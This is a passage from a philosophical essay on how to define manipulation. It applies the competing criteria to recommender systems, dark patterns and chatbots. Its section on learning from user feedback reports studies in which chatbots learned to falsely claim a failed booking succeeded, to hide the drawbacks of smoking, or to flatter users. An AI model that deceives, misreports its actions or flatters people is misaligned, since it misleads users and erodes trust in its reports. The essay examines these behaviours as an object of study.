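The case for using final values is that people often understand a choice better in hindsight. A child who resents piano practice may be grateful for it at thirty. But if a system can produce that gratitude, almost anything it does is acceptable under this baseline. Extreme news does better by this standard than by any other in the table. The same paper compares this baseline to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. In that method, people judge replies after reading them, so if a reply has flattered or misled them, their ratings reflect that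 too.

A compromise is the "natural shift", the way the user's values would have changed without the system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) define it ideally as how people's preferences would develop if they could see and process all the available content. Nobody can observe such people, so the researchers approximate the natural shift with a recommender that chooses content at random.

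In a test on simulated users over ten rounds, a far-sighted recommender, which planned ahead, earned 7.49 in engagement, while a short-sighted one, which considered only the next choice, earned 5.71. But judged by users' initial preferences, the same content scored −0.08 for the far-sighted recommender and 1.99 for the short-sighted one. By the natural-shift baseline, the scores were −1.09 and 2.01. Adding both baselines to the far-sighted recommender's objective cut its engagement to 5.28 but raised its other two scores to 6.21 and 4.57. The researchers chose a simulation in which planning ahead would lead to manipulation, so the result shows that the problem can arise and that their measure can detect it, but not how often it happens to real people.

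The natural shift also has problems as a baseline. It is unclear what "without the system" means for a social media feed, since the alternative could be random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. What would have happened naturally may also be bad. If the user's friends were already drawing her towards extreme news, this baseline favours letting the app do it too, as the last row of the table shows. And if she would have kept some prejudice for life without the app, helping her lose it would count against the app. Many people use technology because they hope to change in ways they otherwise wouldn't.

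Better numbers would not solve this. Suppose the app plays music instead, with familiar pop songs as the moderate items and string quartets as the extreme ones. The user enjoys her first quartet a little less than a pop song, but enjoys later ones much more. All the totals in the first three rows stay the same, yet most people would say the app broadened her taste. Carroll and colleagues also point out in the 2024 paper that an influence can look desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story. So if the news app manipulates its user and the music app doesn't, the difference must lie in how each app changed its user or in whether the new values are better, and the totals don't measure either.

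One cautious response is to allow only influence that every version of the user, before and after their values change, would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. This protects Alice's earlier self, but Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings doing nothing may be the only policy that meets this standard.

Another approach is to ask users. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that Facebook could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and that platforms could ask users whether they approve of a change after it has happened. I expect this to catch many ordinary cases of regret.

 

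With Alice, though, it would only confirm that her earlier and later answers conflict, and someone would still have to decide which should count.

### What models learn from user feedback

It is easier to show that training on feedback can reward influence over users than to show that it changes what real users value. In one of Williams and Carroll's 2024 simulations, a booking tool failed and the simulated user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

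Another of their simulations is closer to the news app. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it, at least at first, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers admit this set-up was unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with one or two steps. So they did not confirm that a longer horizon makes chatbots more manipulative, though they expect better training methods would confirm it.

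Feedback from real users has at least made models more ingratiating. Before OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, some expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users who liked it. In effect, it relied on the judgment of people the model had already had a chance to influence.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such training on real people. The researchers used ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot replies in 2023 to train two versions of a small open model, one on everybody's ratings together and one that also adapted to each individual. Two years later, 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, talked to both versions, to the original model and to one that was only given a description of them. The participants did not know which model was which.

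Participants preferred the two models trained on ratings. An AI grader also rated those models more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63 points. Participants rewarded both traits, but they rewarded specific, concrete answers about twice as much as sycophancy, and the trained models gave more of those answers too. Adapting a model to the individual added little beyond training on everyone's ratings.

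This is evidence that ordinary ratings push models towards pleasing people. It does not show that the models learned to change anyone. The training compared replies to the same message, so it gave no direct reward for changing a person now to earn better ratings later. Developers can reward influence more directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which training a model on whether it had convinced people made it more persuasive.

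Kirk and colleagues also asked participants whether their 2023 descriptions of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Ninety-two percent agreed, even though the share using chatbots daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. This is mildly reassuring, but seeing their old answers may have encouraged people to agree with them, and the question was about what they wanted from AI, not what they valued in life. The study also had no comparison group of people who had avoided chatbots, so it cannot show how participants' preferences would have changed without chatbot use.

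## Hidden influence, bypassed reason and induced mistakes

Judging a technology by its effect on people's values requires knowing what those values are and how they would have developed without it. Most philosophers who write about manipulation avoid that problem by looking at how an influence works, or at the kind of error it is meant to produce. By their criteria, a technology can be manipulative even if it gives its users exactly what they want, and it can leave them worse off without being manipulative.

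### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. The influence is covert if people are not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. The weaknesses can be biases that nearly everyone has, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or personal vulnerabilities, such as a particular fear.

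The argument for this definition starts from the fact that persuasion and coercion are both open, in that people who hear an argument or a threat usually know what the other person is trying to do. Countless things influence us all the time, and we mostly don't feel manipulated, because we can notice these influences and include them in our own explanation of our choices. We can't do that with a hidden influence, and we feel "played" when we discover it.

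The definition fits some technology well. A psychiatrist who advertises on a health website, where people are already looking for help, is not hiding anything. But if an advertising system shows the same advert only to people it has identified as probably depressed, at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst, Susser and colleagues would call that manipulative. They add that people stop noticing the devices and layouts they use every day, so a familiar app can influence them without anyone having to disguise it.

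The second advert might well not count as manipulation under the against-values criterion, since many people who answer it would be glad on reflection to have found a psychiatrist. Susser and colleagues accept that the two criteria give different results here. They think manipulation harms people even when it leads them towards ends they chose for themselves, because the harm is to how they decide. A man whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be pleased, but he might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. The results can also differ the other way round. If a gambler knows that a betting app sends its offers on payday because that is when he is weakest, and he loses his rent anyway, the app has led him away from what he values without hiding anything.

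### What has to be hidden?

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that "hidden" could refer to the influencer's aim, the psychological mechanism or the source of the influence. If manipulation is influence from a hidden source, any unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative, including an accurate bus timetable. If it is influence with a hidden aim, hardly any advertising would be manipulative, because everyone knows that adverts are meant to sell things.

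Susser and colleagues say that the target must be unaware of the manipulator's "strategy", which seems to mean the mechanism of influence. But people rarely know the mechanism behind any of their decisions. Psychologists who study mental shortcuts think that many ordinary choices come from processes we are not conscious of, and most of these are harmless. The definition must therefore rely heavily on the condition about exploiting weaknesses to separate manipulation from harmless influence, and it needs to explain what counts as exploiting one.

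In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill compares homeowners who bake cookies just before a viewing, because they know the smell makes buyers more likely to make an offer, with a bakery that puts fresh cookies by an open window to draw in passers-by. Barnhill thinks the homeowners are manipulating people and the bakery is not. Hiddenness can't explain the difference, because the passers-by may know no more about the bakery's methods than the buyers know about the homeowners'. Her explanation is that a nice smell is an acceptable reason to buy a cookie but a poor reason to buy a house.

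One of the buyers might have read about the trick, recognise it at the door, and still offer more than she meant to. Klenk thinks she has still been manipulated, which would make the case a false negative for the hidden-influence criterion. A defender could reply that she knows about the trick in general but not how much it is adding to her offer. But almost nobody can tell how much any one influence contributed to a decision, even when it was a good argument, so almost every influence would then count as hidden. The against-values criterion gives a simpler answer, which is that the smell manipulated her if she would consider her offer too high given the facts and time to think.

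Klenk's other counterexample is the roach motel, where a customer who has spent half an hour looking for the cancel button knows that the company is trying to wear her down. Susser and colleagues can reject this counterexample, because they say that some dark patterns openly inconvenience people and so aren't manipulative. They could also say that the company manipulated her earlier, when she signed up without knowing how hard it would be to leave.

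That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover a company that states in large print on its sign-up page that cancelling takes a forty-minute phone call. Although the company hides nothing, it still keeps people paying for something they would rather drop, which is manipulation under the against-values criterion.

### Users who recognised the trick

Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, tested whether people can spot dark patterns and whether spotting them helps. They showed 406 people in the UK ten designs based on real websites and apps, each for 10 to 40 seconds. Nine of the designs contained dark patterns. Participants then described anything in the design that might influence them and what the service provider hoped to gain. Fifty-nine percent of participants correctly identified the dark pattern in at least five of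 the nine designs.

The researchers then explained the tricks and asked participants how likely each design was to influence them, on a scale from −2 to 2. The answers varied a lot:

| Design | Share who fully identified the trick | Average rating of its likely influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel page warning that only two rooms are left | 84% | 0.39 |
| Refusal button reading "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes" | 71% | −0.85 |
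| Next episode starts by itself after a countdown | 49% | 0.72 |
| Account page that offers to disable an account and hides how to delete it | 16% | 0.36 |

People who spotted more of the tricks rated themselves slightly less likely to fall for them, but general awareness that design can influence one's choices made no difference on average. The paper's title quotes a participant who felt fairly well informed about manipulative practices and was talking about video streaming and booking accommodation.

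Klenk, in Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), cites this study as evidence that clear cases of manipulation are often not covert. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers told people to search for tricks and measured only what they said about themselves, not what they did. Someone who notices the warning about two remaining rooms may also not know whether it is true, which leaves something important hidden. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues also define dark patterns partly as designs that lead users into decisions they would not make if fully informed and able to choose alternatives. This definition is close to the against-values criterion, so the researchers partly assumed that these designs were manipulative whether or not users noticed them.

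The countdown to the next episode is the hardest case for the hidden-influence criterion. Viewers can see it and its purpose is obvious, yet participants thought it more likely to influence them than anything else they saw. A defender of the criterion could say the countdown isn't manipulative, and participants might agree, because it was the only one of the nine designs they found acceptable on average.

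### Does the criterion blame the victim?

Klenk's main objection to the hidden-influence criterion, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), is that it makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices the influence. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a customer a more expensive model by asking her to imagine her colleagues' faces when they see it. If she sees through this, the criterion implies that he has not manipulated her, even though he did exactly the same thing to an earlier customer who didn't notice. Klenk adds that the criterion seems to give victims a duty to notice. It may also encourage governments to educate the public instead of regulating companies, because education is politically easier.

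Distinguishing manipulative influence from manipulated behaviour mostly answers the first part of this objection. The salesman's question was a manipulative influence both times, but it produced manipulated behaviour only once. Klenk considers this reply, but says that Susser and colleagues reject it. Susser and colleagues do say that a manipulator succeeds only if the target stays unaware. But they also say that attempted covertness is central to manipulation, so it seems they could count failed attempts as manipulative.

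The point about duty is not very convincing either. A burglar is to blame for a burglary even if the owner left a window open. Nor do Susser and colleagues leave users to protect themselves, since their policy recommendations include limiting surveillance and questioning personalisation as well as raising awareness. The more serious worry is that companies could escape the criterion by being open, as the subscription company with the forty-minute phone call could try to do by pointing to its large print.

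Counting attempts at concealment doesn't help with influences that nobody tries to hide. In a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk. He makes no secret of wanting her to relapse. Eventually she does, and he gets the job. He seems to have manipulated her even though he was open about his aim.

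### Hidden intentions

Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulators have to hide their intention. On this view, people can be manipulated while fully aware that someone is influencing them, as long as they are wrong about why. Othello, for example, knows that Iago is talking to him about his wife, but thinks Iago is doing it as a friend, for his sake. The view also explains how open flattery can work, since people who misread the motive behind a compliment have less reason to be on their guard.

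Barnhill's example of a guilt trip has two versions, which Bělohrad's view treats differently. In her draft, a father tells his daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to Brazil, when his real objection is that she should be saving money. Because he hides his intention, Bělohrad can count this as manipulation. In the later version, which Klenk quotes, the trip is to New York, and the father really does think that the city is dangerous and that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty about worrying her parents. She may understand exactly what he is doing and why, and still cancel the trip because she feels so guilty.

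The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives plainer counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Parents know that a teenager who nags them for a new phone wants one, and someone whose friends press them to smoke knows what the friends want. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield has suggested a weaker condition, that manipulators need only be able to deny their intentions plausibly, but the nagging teenager doesn't need deniability either.

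Persuasive technology poses another problem, because a recommender system may have no intentions to hide. This is one reason Klenk looks for a criterion that doesn't depend on intentions. The company behind the system does have intentions, but its aim of keeping users watching is widely known.

### Bypassed reason

Another common view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this means producing behaviour without any deliberation, as a subliminal message to buy a drink is supposed to do. Such messages probably don't work as people imagine. More importantly, none of the ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya bypasses deliberation entirely, so the strict version would miss nearly all everyday manipulation.

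If "bypassing reason" means escaping conscious attention, the criterion becomes a form of the hidden-influence criterion. Otherwise, it must mean that manipulation brings non-rational influences into a person's deliberation. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation does not change a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". In their tests of language models, Akbulut and colleagues similarly define harmful manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, and so producing a "faulty mental state".

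Whether this criterion is too broad depends on what counts as reasoning. Klenk interprets reasoning as conscious deliberation and tests the criterion on testimony, meaning what other people tell us. A tourist who asks a local the way to the station usually just believes the answer. If that counts as bypassing reason, much of what anyone knows comes from manipulation. Mental shortcuts are a similar case. People who have heard of only one of two foreign cities tend to guess that it is the larger, and they are often right, because large cities get mentioned more. Using such a shortcut is sensible when it is reliable, and prompting someone to use it need not be manipulative.

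The criterion also misses some manipulation. A boy who starts smoking so that his friends won't drop him may have carefully weighed the real harm of losing them against the drawbacks of smoking. Charm can work similarly, by making someone want to please the charmer, which then gives them a reason to do as the charmer asks. In neither case does the influence bypass the person's reasoning.

One could broaden the idea of reason to include emotions, which seems right in many cases. Frightening pictures of diseased lungs may help a smoker take seriously a risk he already knew about, and asking people to imagine how they would feel if treated as they treat others is a traditional form of moral argument. But then we need a way to distinguish fair appeals to emotion from unfair ones, which is roughly what the criterion was supposed to provide. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks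 at a user's recent purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". Whether this bypasses his reason depends on whether he has reason to be ashamed.

Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, suggests that manipulation makes people's judgement work badly instead of bypassing it. For example, a drug company might make its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers conclude that the blue pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, which contain the same drug. They are using their judgement, and the company has told them nothing false, since a pill has to be some colour. Cohen distinguishes this interference with how judgement operates from deception, which feeds false information into it.

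This distinction is useful for persuasive technology because much of an interface contains no claims. A large green "accept" button next to a small grey "refuse" is neither true nor false. But a person's judgement can work badly without affecting what they end up with. If the blue pills cost the same as the orange ones, customers may not mind having chosen them for a silly reason, and there is no manipulation under the against-values criterion. If they cost twice as much, the company is at fault on both views.

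Bypassing views handle the vaccine case better than Tarsney's version of the against-values criterion does. In that case, a chatbot's accurate summary persuades a man who reasons badly about small risks. On any sensible bypassing view, the summary did not manipulate him, because the chatbot gave him relevant facts and he responded to them.

### Induced mistakes

To say that someone's judgement works badly, we need some idea of what working well would mean. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed one in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). He wanted to know what cases such as lying, tempting and playing on emotions have in common. Another of his cases is a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and he ended up lecturing from the hallway.

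His answer was that a manipulator operates three psychological "levers": belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what people think they have reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters most in the situation. Manipulation is the attempt to move a lever away from its ideal setting, and deception is the special case in which the lever is belief. Skinner's students used desire, by making him want to stand in the hallway in a way unrelated to any reason he had to stand there.

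On this account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on its direction, so a non-rational influence can be innocent. Suppose someone describes starving children in vivid detail to make a listener feel as sad as their situation deserves. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling", because it moves the listener's emotions towards the ideal. The pictures of diseased lungs are innocent too, if they make the smoker about as worried as he should be. The account also explains Barnhill's pair of cases, because wanting a cookie for its smell is fine but wanting a house for its smell is a mistake.

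A mistake can still lead to a good decision. In another of Barnhill's cases, a stubborn patient refuses his heart medicine until a nurse says flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" He smiles and takes it. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, but it isn't under the against-values criterion, assuming he would want to take the medicine if he thought about it properly. I agree with Barnhill, though manipulation is rarely more harmless than this.

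Barnhill, however, thinks Noggle's original account is too broad. Suppose an adviser truthfully tells a president that starting a war would help win the next election, and the president starts one. The president's self-interest has become grotesquely excessive, which is a failure by any decent ideal. But the adviser has only supplied information that the president used badly, which isn't manipulation. Barnhill therefore adds that the failure must be of a kind that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, against the person's interests. Her amendment makes outcomes relevant again, but it concerns what such failures usually lead to, so the nurse's flirting still counts as manipulation.

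### Mistaken by whose standard?

Noggle considered three standards for what counts as a mistake. He doubted that there is an objective standard for emotions, because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. He thought the target's own standard was wrong because influencers who did not know it could never tell whether they were manipulating anyone. He settled on the influencer's standard, by which manipulators try to produce what they themselves believe to be a mistake, much as liars say what they believe to be false.

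This has odd results in the later version of the guilt trip, where Janice's father thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty. By his standard she is making no mistake, so he hasn't manipulated her, even though the case is supposed to be an obvious example of open manipulation.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, gives more extreme examples. A racist school principal talks down to a student to make her afraid, sincerely believing that fear is the proper state for someone like her. Egon, who cares only about himself, believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his purposes. Neither counts as a manipulator by their own standards. Werner argues that Noggle's account can't workably require influencers to consider what is good for the other person from that person's point of view if it also holds that the validity of the influencer's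 beliefs about that person's ideal state doesn't matter.

A company could be in Egon's position. If its managers sincerely believed that the ideal customer never logs off, then by their standard nothing they did to keep people online would be manipulative. And a recommender system presumably has no ideals for its users.

Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, which works best for beliefs. If a booking site shows two rooms left when there are forty, guests who believe it are mistaken, whatever anyone thinks. For emotions, an objective standard would probably leave a developer or regulator to decide how much fear or guilt is appropriate.

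It may be worth returning to the target's standard and asking which of their beliefs, desires and emotions people would regard as mistakes under Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. The test would then cover the states of mind that lead to a choice as well as the choice itself. It gives the right result for the smoker whose health app invented signs of lung damage, because she would still endorse quitting but would regard her fear of that damage as a mistake. Noggle's worry about ignorance is also less pressing for a company that can survey its users, and people can presumably manipulate others without realising it. The test would still share some of the against-values criterion's problems, since a system that changed its users' ideals could also change what they regard as a mistake.

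### Pressure

Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail don't obviously cause any false belief or inappropriate feeling. They work by making refusal unpleasant. Noggle's early account therefore doesn't easily explain why they can be manipulative.

Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, tries to explain both pressure and trickery with a single theory, the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, manipulative pressure works when and because the target chooses akratically, meaning against their own better judgement. Someone who stays for another drink while thinking they should go home is choosing akratically. If Tonya gives in to Irving's nagging while still thinking that Y is the better option, her mistake is in her choice, not in her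 beliefs or feelings.

This part of the theory is close to the against-values criterion, because an akratic choice is by definition one that the person judges to be worse. The two differ mainly when the person's judgement is badly informed. Suppose an app nags a man into selling shares that he thinks he should keep but would want to sell if he knew more about the company. On the Mistake Account, the app has manipulated him, but it has moved him towards what he would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.

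A bigger difficulty is that giving in to pressure can be sensible. If Tonya only slightly prefers Y, and Irving will otherwise nag her for another month, doing X to keep the peace may be the right decision. I can see no mistake on her part, but Irving still seems to have manipulated her. The patient who takes a drug to stay on good terms with a disapproving doctor may have made no mistake either. The encyclopedia says it remains to be seen whether Noggle's claim about akrasia will convince people.

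The subscription that is hard to cancel raises the same problem. The Mistake Account covers customers who give up out of weakness while still thinking they should persevere. But it doesn't cover a customer who correctly decides that saving one last payment of £5 isn't worth forty minutes on the phone.

Barnhill's distinction between two kinds of manipulation helps to describe this customer. Some manipulators get people to respond badly to a situation, while others change the situation so that the response they want becomes the right one. In her example of the second kind, one parent doesn't want to go camping. While the couple are still discussing it, the other parent asks the children who wants to go. They cheer, which gives the reluctant parent a good reason to agree. Barnhill sets the second kind aside because she has no account that covers both.

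The against-values criterion covers both cases. Without the obstacle, the customer would have cancelled, which she regards as better than paying another £5. But the criterion also covers the robber's victim, who has been coerced.

### Definitions by list

If no single feature covers every case, a definition could list several. Joel Rudinow did this in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, offer a longer list for AI systems that communicate in language. Such a system manipulates a person if the person registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the system, and if the response results from at least one of the following:

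- something has bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person has adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person is under pressure, because the system will impose a cost for not doing what it says.

A response benefits a chatbot if it earns more reward under the objective that its developers trained it to pursue, even if the chatbot doesn't intend anything. This condition is meant to separate manipulation that the training encourages from random errors.

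The table compares how the criteria apply to some of the cases so far. "Bypassed reason" here has the broad sense of non-rational influence, and the last column assumes that the person's response benefits the system or person responsible for the influence.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassed reason | Induced mistake | Against values | Kenton and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer who knows the cookie trick still overpays | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
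| A customer sensibly gives up on cancelling | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A fake lung test frightens a smoker into quitting | Yes | Debatable | Yes | No | Yes |
| A nurse's flirting gets a patient to take his medicine | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accurate but frightening pictures get a smoker to quit | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| An accurate summary persuades the man who reasons badly about vaccines | No | No | No | Yes | No |

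The list does fairly well. It covers the first four cases, which most people would probably call manipulation or something close to it, and leaves out the vaccine summary. Its one clear false positive is the frightening pictures, which it includes because the idea of bypassed reason is broad. Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may also include stories that play on the emotions and jokes that work by making people briefly believe something false. But they are concerned with safety, and would rather include too many influences than too few.

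Their other conditions may make the definition too narrow. It requires the person to respond, so a companion app that tries to make every user feel guilty for leaving does not count as manipulative when users leave anyway. A developer who relied on this definition would look for manipulated behaviour and could miss much manipulative influence. The condition about benefit could also exclude a chatbot that learned guilt-tripping from the human writing it was trained on and gains no reward when the tactic works.

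Klenk objects that lists don't explain what the different kinds of manipulation have in common, and that a measure that works against one kind may do nothing about another. For example, a disclaimer may help with hidden influence but not with nagging. Klenk adds that if the kinds are wrong for different reasons, they may also need different responses from regulators, who tend to treat manipulation as one thing.

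The first of these is a real drawback for anyone who wants to understand manipulation. The practical objection is less persuasive, because a disclaimer would be just as useless against nagging even if philosophers found a perfect single definition. With a list, developers can at least see that they have more than one problem to solve.

One could also treat the items on a list as signs of manipulation, none of which is enough by itself. That would deal with the frightening pictures, and programs that detect hate speech work in roughly this way. Klenk doubts that a similar program could detect manipulation from a chatbot's words alone. "You promised to give it to me!" might be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder of a promise. One would probably have to know why the speaker chose to say it to tell which it is.

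## Klenk's account: indifference to the user's reasons

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation by why an influencer chose a particular means of influence. Influence is manipulative when it aims at some effect on a person and the influencer did not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to that person. For example, "You promised to give it to me!" is manipulative if the speaker says it only because it tends to work.

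The condition about aiming at an effect excludes accidents. A very tall man may intimidate people by walking into a room, but he isn't manipulating them. Almost everyone who speaks wants some effect, though, so manipulation differs from other deliberate influence mainly in meeting the condition about reasons.

In his earlier paper on "careless" influence, Klenk states that condition more fully. A manipulator disregards whether the chosen method reveals to the target any reasons to do what the manipulator wants, and would have chosen the same method even if it revealed none. The manipulator need not be aware of this disregard or get what they want.

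Someone can care about other people and still disregard whether a method of influence reveals reasons to them. A school cafeteria manager who puts the salad at the front may care a great deal about the pupils' health, and the pupils may have excellent reasons to eat salad. On Klenk's account, the manager still manipulates them, because the manager put the salad there to change what they pick up, and its position does not show them why they should choose it.

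The account deals well with pressure. A company that makes customers spend forty minutes on the phone to cancel did not choose that process to help them decide whether to stay. On this account, it therefore manipulates even a customer who sensibly gives up trying to cancel, though it hid nothing from her and she made no mistake. The account is less clear about guilt trips. Klenk counts Janice's father as a manipulator, but if the father talks about her parents' fear because he thinks it is a good reason for her to stay at home, he is trying to reveal a reason to her, even if he does so unfairly.

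### Careless, negligent, indifferent

Klenk has changed the name of his view more than once. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (2020), he called manipulation "careless" influence and added that he did not mean negligence. A year later, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he called it negligent influence. He now prefers "indifference" because "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy. Iago, for example, plans his manipulation of Othello carefully, but he is indifferent to whether anything he says helps Othello see how things really are.

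"Negligence" also normally means failing in a duty, whereas people can be indifferent to something without owing anyone anything. According to the 2021 manuscript, manipulators violate a norm of care that people owe one another. In an interview for the Rathenau Instituut's *AI and manipulation*, Klenk likewise said that the negligence is always a failing by the manipulator. The paper on careless influence, by contrast, treats "manipulative" as a morally neutral description and suggests that parents often manipulate young children permissibly. "Indifference" suits this neutral version better.

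Under all three names, Klenk compares manipulation with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Frankfurt's liar wants to communicate something false, while the bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk's manipulator is similar, but doesn't care whether his influence reveals reasons, which is broader than not caring about truth, and he can work without words, for example through the smell of cookies or the colour of a button. Klenk therefore treats bullshit as one kind of manipulation.

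He applies the comparison to a fraudster who uses generative AI to write a text message that seems to come from a child in distress. The fraudster only wants the parent's money, and would tell the truth if that brought in more. This seems right about his motives, but it doesn't show that the account handles this case better than its rivals, because the fraudster also plainly intends the parent to make a mistake. People who share fake news to show which side they are on are a better example, because they may not be trying to mislead anyone.

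### Influence that nobody intended

Klenk allows "aim" to mean function, in the sense in which an animal, an automated system or even a simple tool can have a goal. The function of a roach motel is to keep subscribers from leaving, and that explains the design of the page whether or not any one person decided on it. Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, has said that the company asked itself how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. Even with such an admission, Klenk thinks the connection between what an executive intended and what the site does to a particular user is tenuous, and the function of the design is easier to establish.

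His main example, YouTube's "watch next" system, meets both conditions. Its function is to keep people watching, and if an extremist video will do that, the system offers it whether or not the viewer has any reason to watch.

Web shops provide a smaller example. Many run A/B tests, in which software shows some visitors one version of a page and the rest another, then counts the sales. Klenk notes, citing Brignull, that some tools then install the winning version automatically. Suppose one version has a countdown clock that restarts whenever the visitor reloads the page. That version sells more, so the tool installs it. The owner never meant to trick anybody and may not know that the clock exists, so nobody counts as a manipulator under the mistake criterion, at least as Noggle states it. Klenk says that someone in her position acts manipulatively, because she wanted an effect and was indifferent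 to how the tool achieved it.

That may be unfair to the owner, who perhaps expected the tool to test only minor changes, such as different shades of blue. It is more plausible that the page functions manipulatively, since the clock is there only because it increases sales. But suppose the winning version had instead contained a clearer description of the returns policy. The tool would have installed it for the same reason, so on Klenk's account the page would still be manipulative.

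### Good arguments, chosen because they work

Klenk accepts this sort of result. He borrows a case from Moti Gorin in which a politician wins over voters with rational arguments. She doesn't care whether the arguments are true and uses them only because she thinks they are her best chance of winning. Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters, even if every argument is sound. He also imagines Donald Trump discovering that voters were rational and fully informed, and switching to good arguments only because he thinks they are his best chance of winning.

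A company can be in the politician's position. The nutrition app Cronometer sends new customers an email saying that people who log at least one activity in their first week usually keep using the app. That is arguably a reason to log something. Klenk says that if the company sends the email because giving reasons happens to be the most reliable way to get people to act, its real intention is to maximise the chance that they act. The email is then manipulative by his definition.

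The case for calling the politician manipulative is that she would lie tomorrow if lies worked better. That is a good reason not to trust her, but it concerns what she would do in other circumstances. Here, the voters heard sound arguments and responded to them. If they later learn why she chose those arguments, they should probably check her next speech more carefully, but they have no reason to change their minds about this one. It seems more accurate to call her a manipulative person who did not manipulate anyone on this occasion.

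In the version in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, she argues for protecting the environment but does not care about it. That alone doesn't make her indifferent in Klenk's sense, because a cynic could still choose arguments in order to show voters what reasons they have. Klenk says that a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the ends of the people who read it.

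The formal definition in that manuscript doesn't settle the matter. It gives two statements that are true of honest influencers:

- if the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one;
- the method the influencer chose does reveal reasons to the target.

In one sentence Klenk says manipulators violate both statements, and in the next he says they violate one or the other. The politician's arguments reveal reasons, so she violates only the statement about what she would have done otherwise, and she isn't a manipulator if manipulators must violate both. If violating either is enough, she is a manipulator, but so is a well-meaning teacher whose explanation confuses the whole class. Klenk can include the politician and exclude the teacher by using only the statement about what the influencer would have done otherwise, which is roughly what his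 later versions use.

### Testing one reply

Nobody can observe indifference directly, so Klenk suggests looking for it by asking what would have happened if circumstances had been different. The health assistant's message, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal", is a good test case. Suppose the meal was a very salty pizza, and the assistant has a record that the user has high blood pressure and that his doctor has told him to cut down on salt.

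In the 2024 article, Klenk proposes comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this user in this situation. A reply with that aim might have said that the pizza contained a whole day's salt allowance and suggested something less salty from the same restaurant. The actual reply mentions neither salt nor blood pressure. Klenk would take this discrepancy as a sign of indifference.

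It is only an indication, because the assistant might just be bad at its job. Its developers may have trained it to explain things, but it may have picked up the scolding from magazine articles about dieting. An assistant can also reveal reasons in more than one way. If the user had asked it to be blunt and had promised his family he would stop ordering pizza, a reply about shame might be a clumsy reminder of that promise.

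His earlier papers suggest a different comparison, keeping the influencer's aims fixed and asking whether it would still have used the same method if the method had revealed no reasons. Testers can partly do this with a chatbot. They could give the assistant the same purchase history but add that the pizza was for the neighbours. If it still tells the user to be ashamed, its reply probably doesn't depend on whether he has anything to be ashamed of. Klenk describes a similar test for notifications from the meditation app Headspace, but the paper reverses the answer. It says the notifications are manipulative if the designers would *not* have chosen them had they revealed no reasons, whereas by Klenk's definition they are manipulative if the designers would have chosen them anyway.

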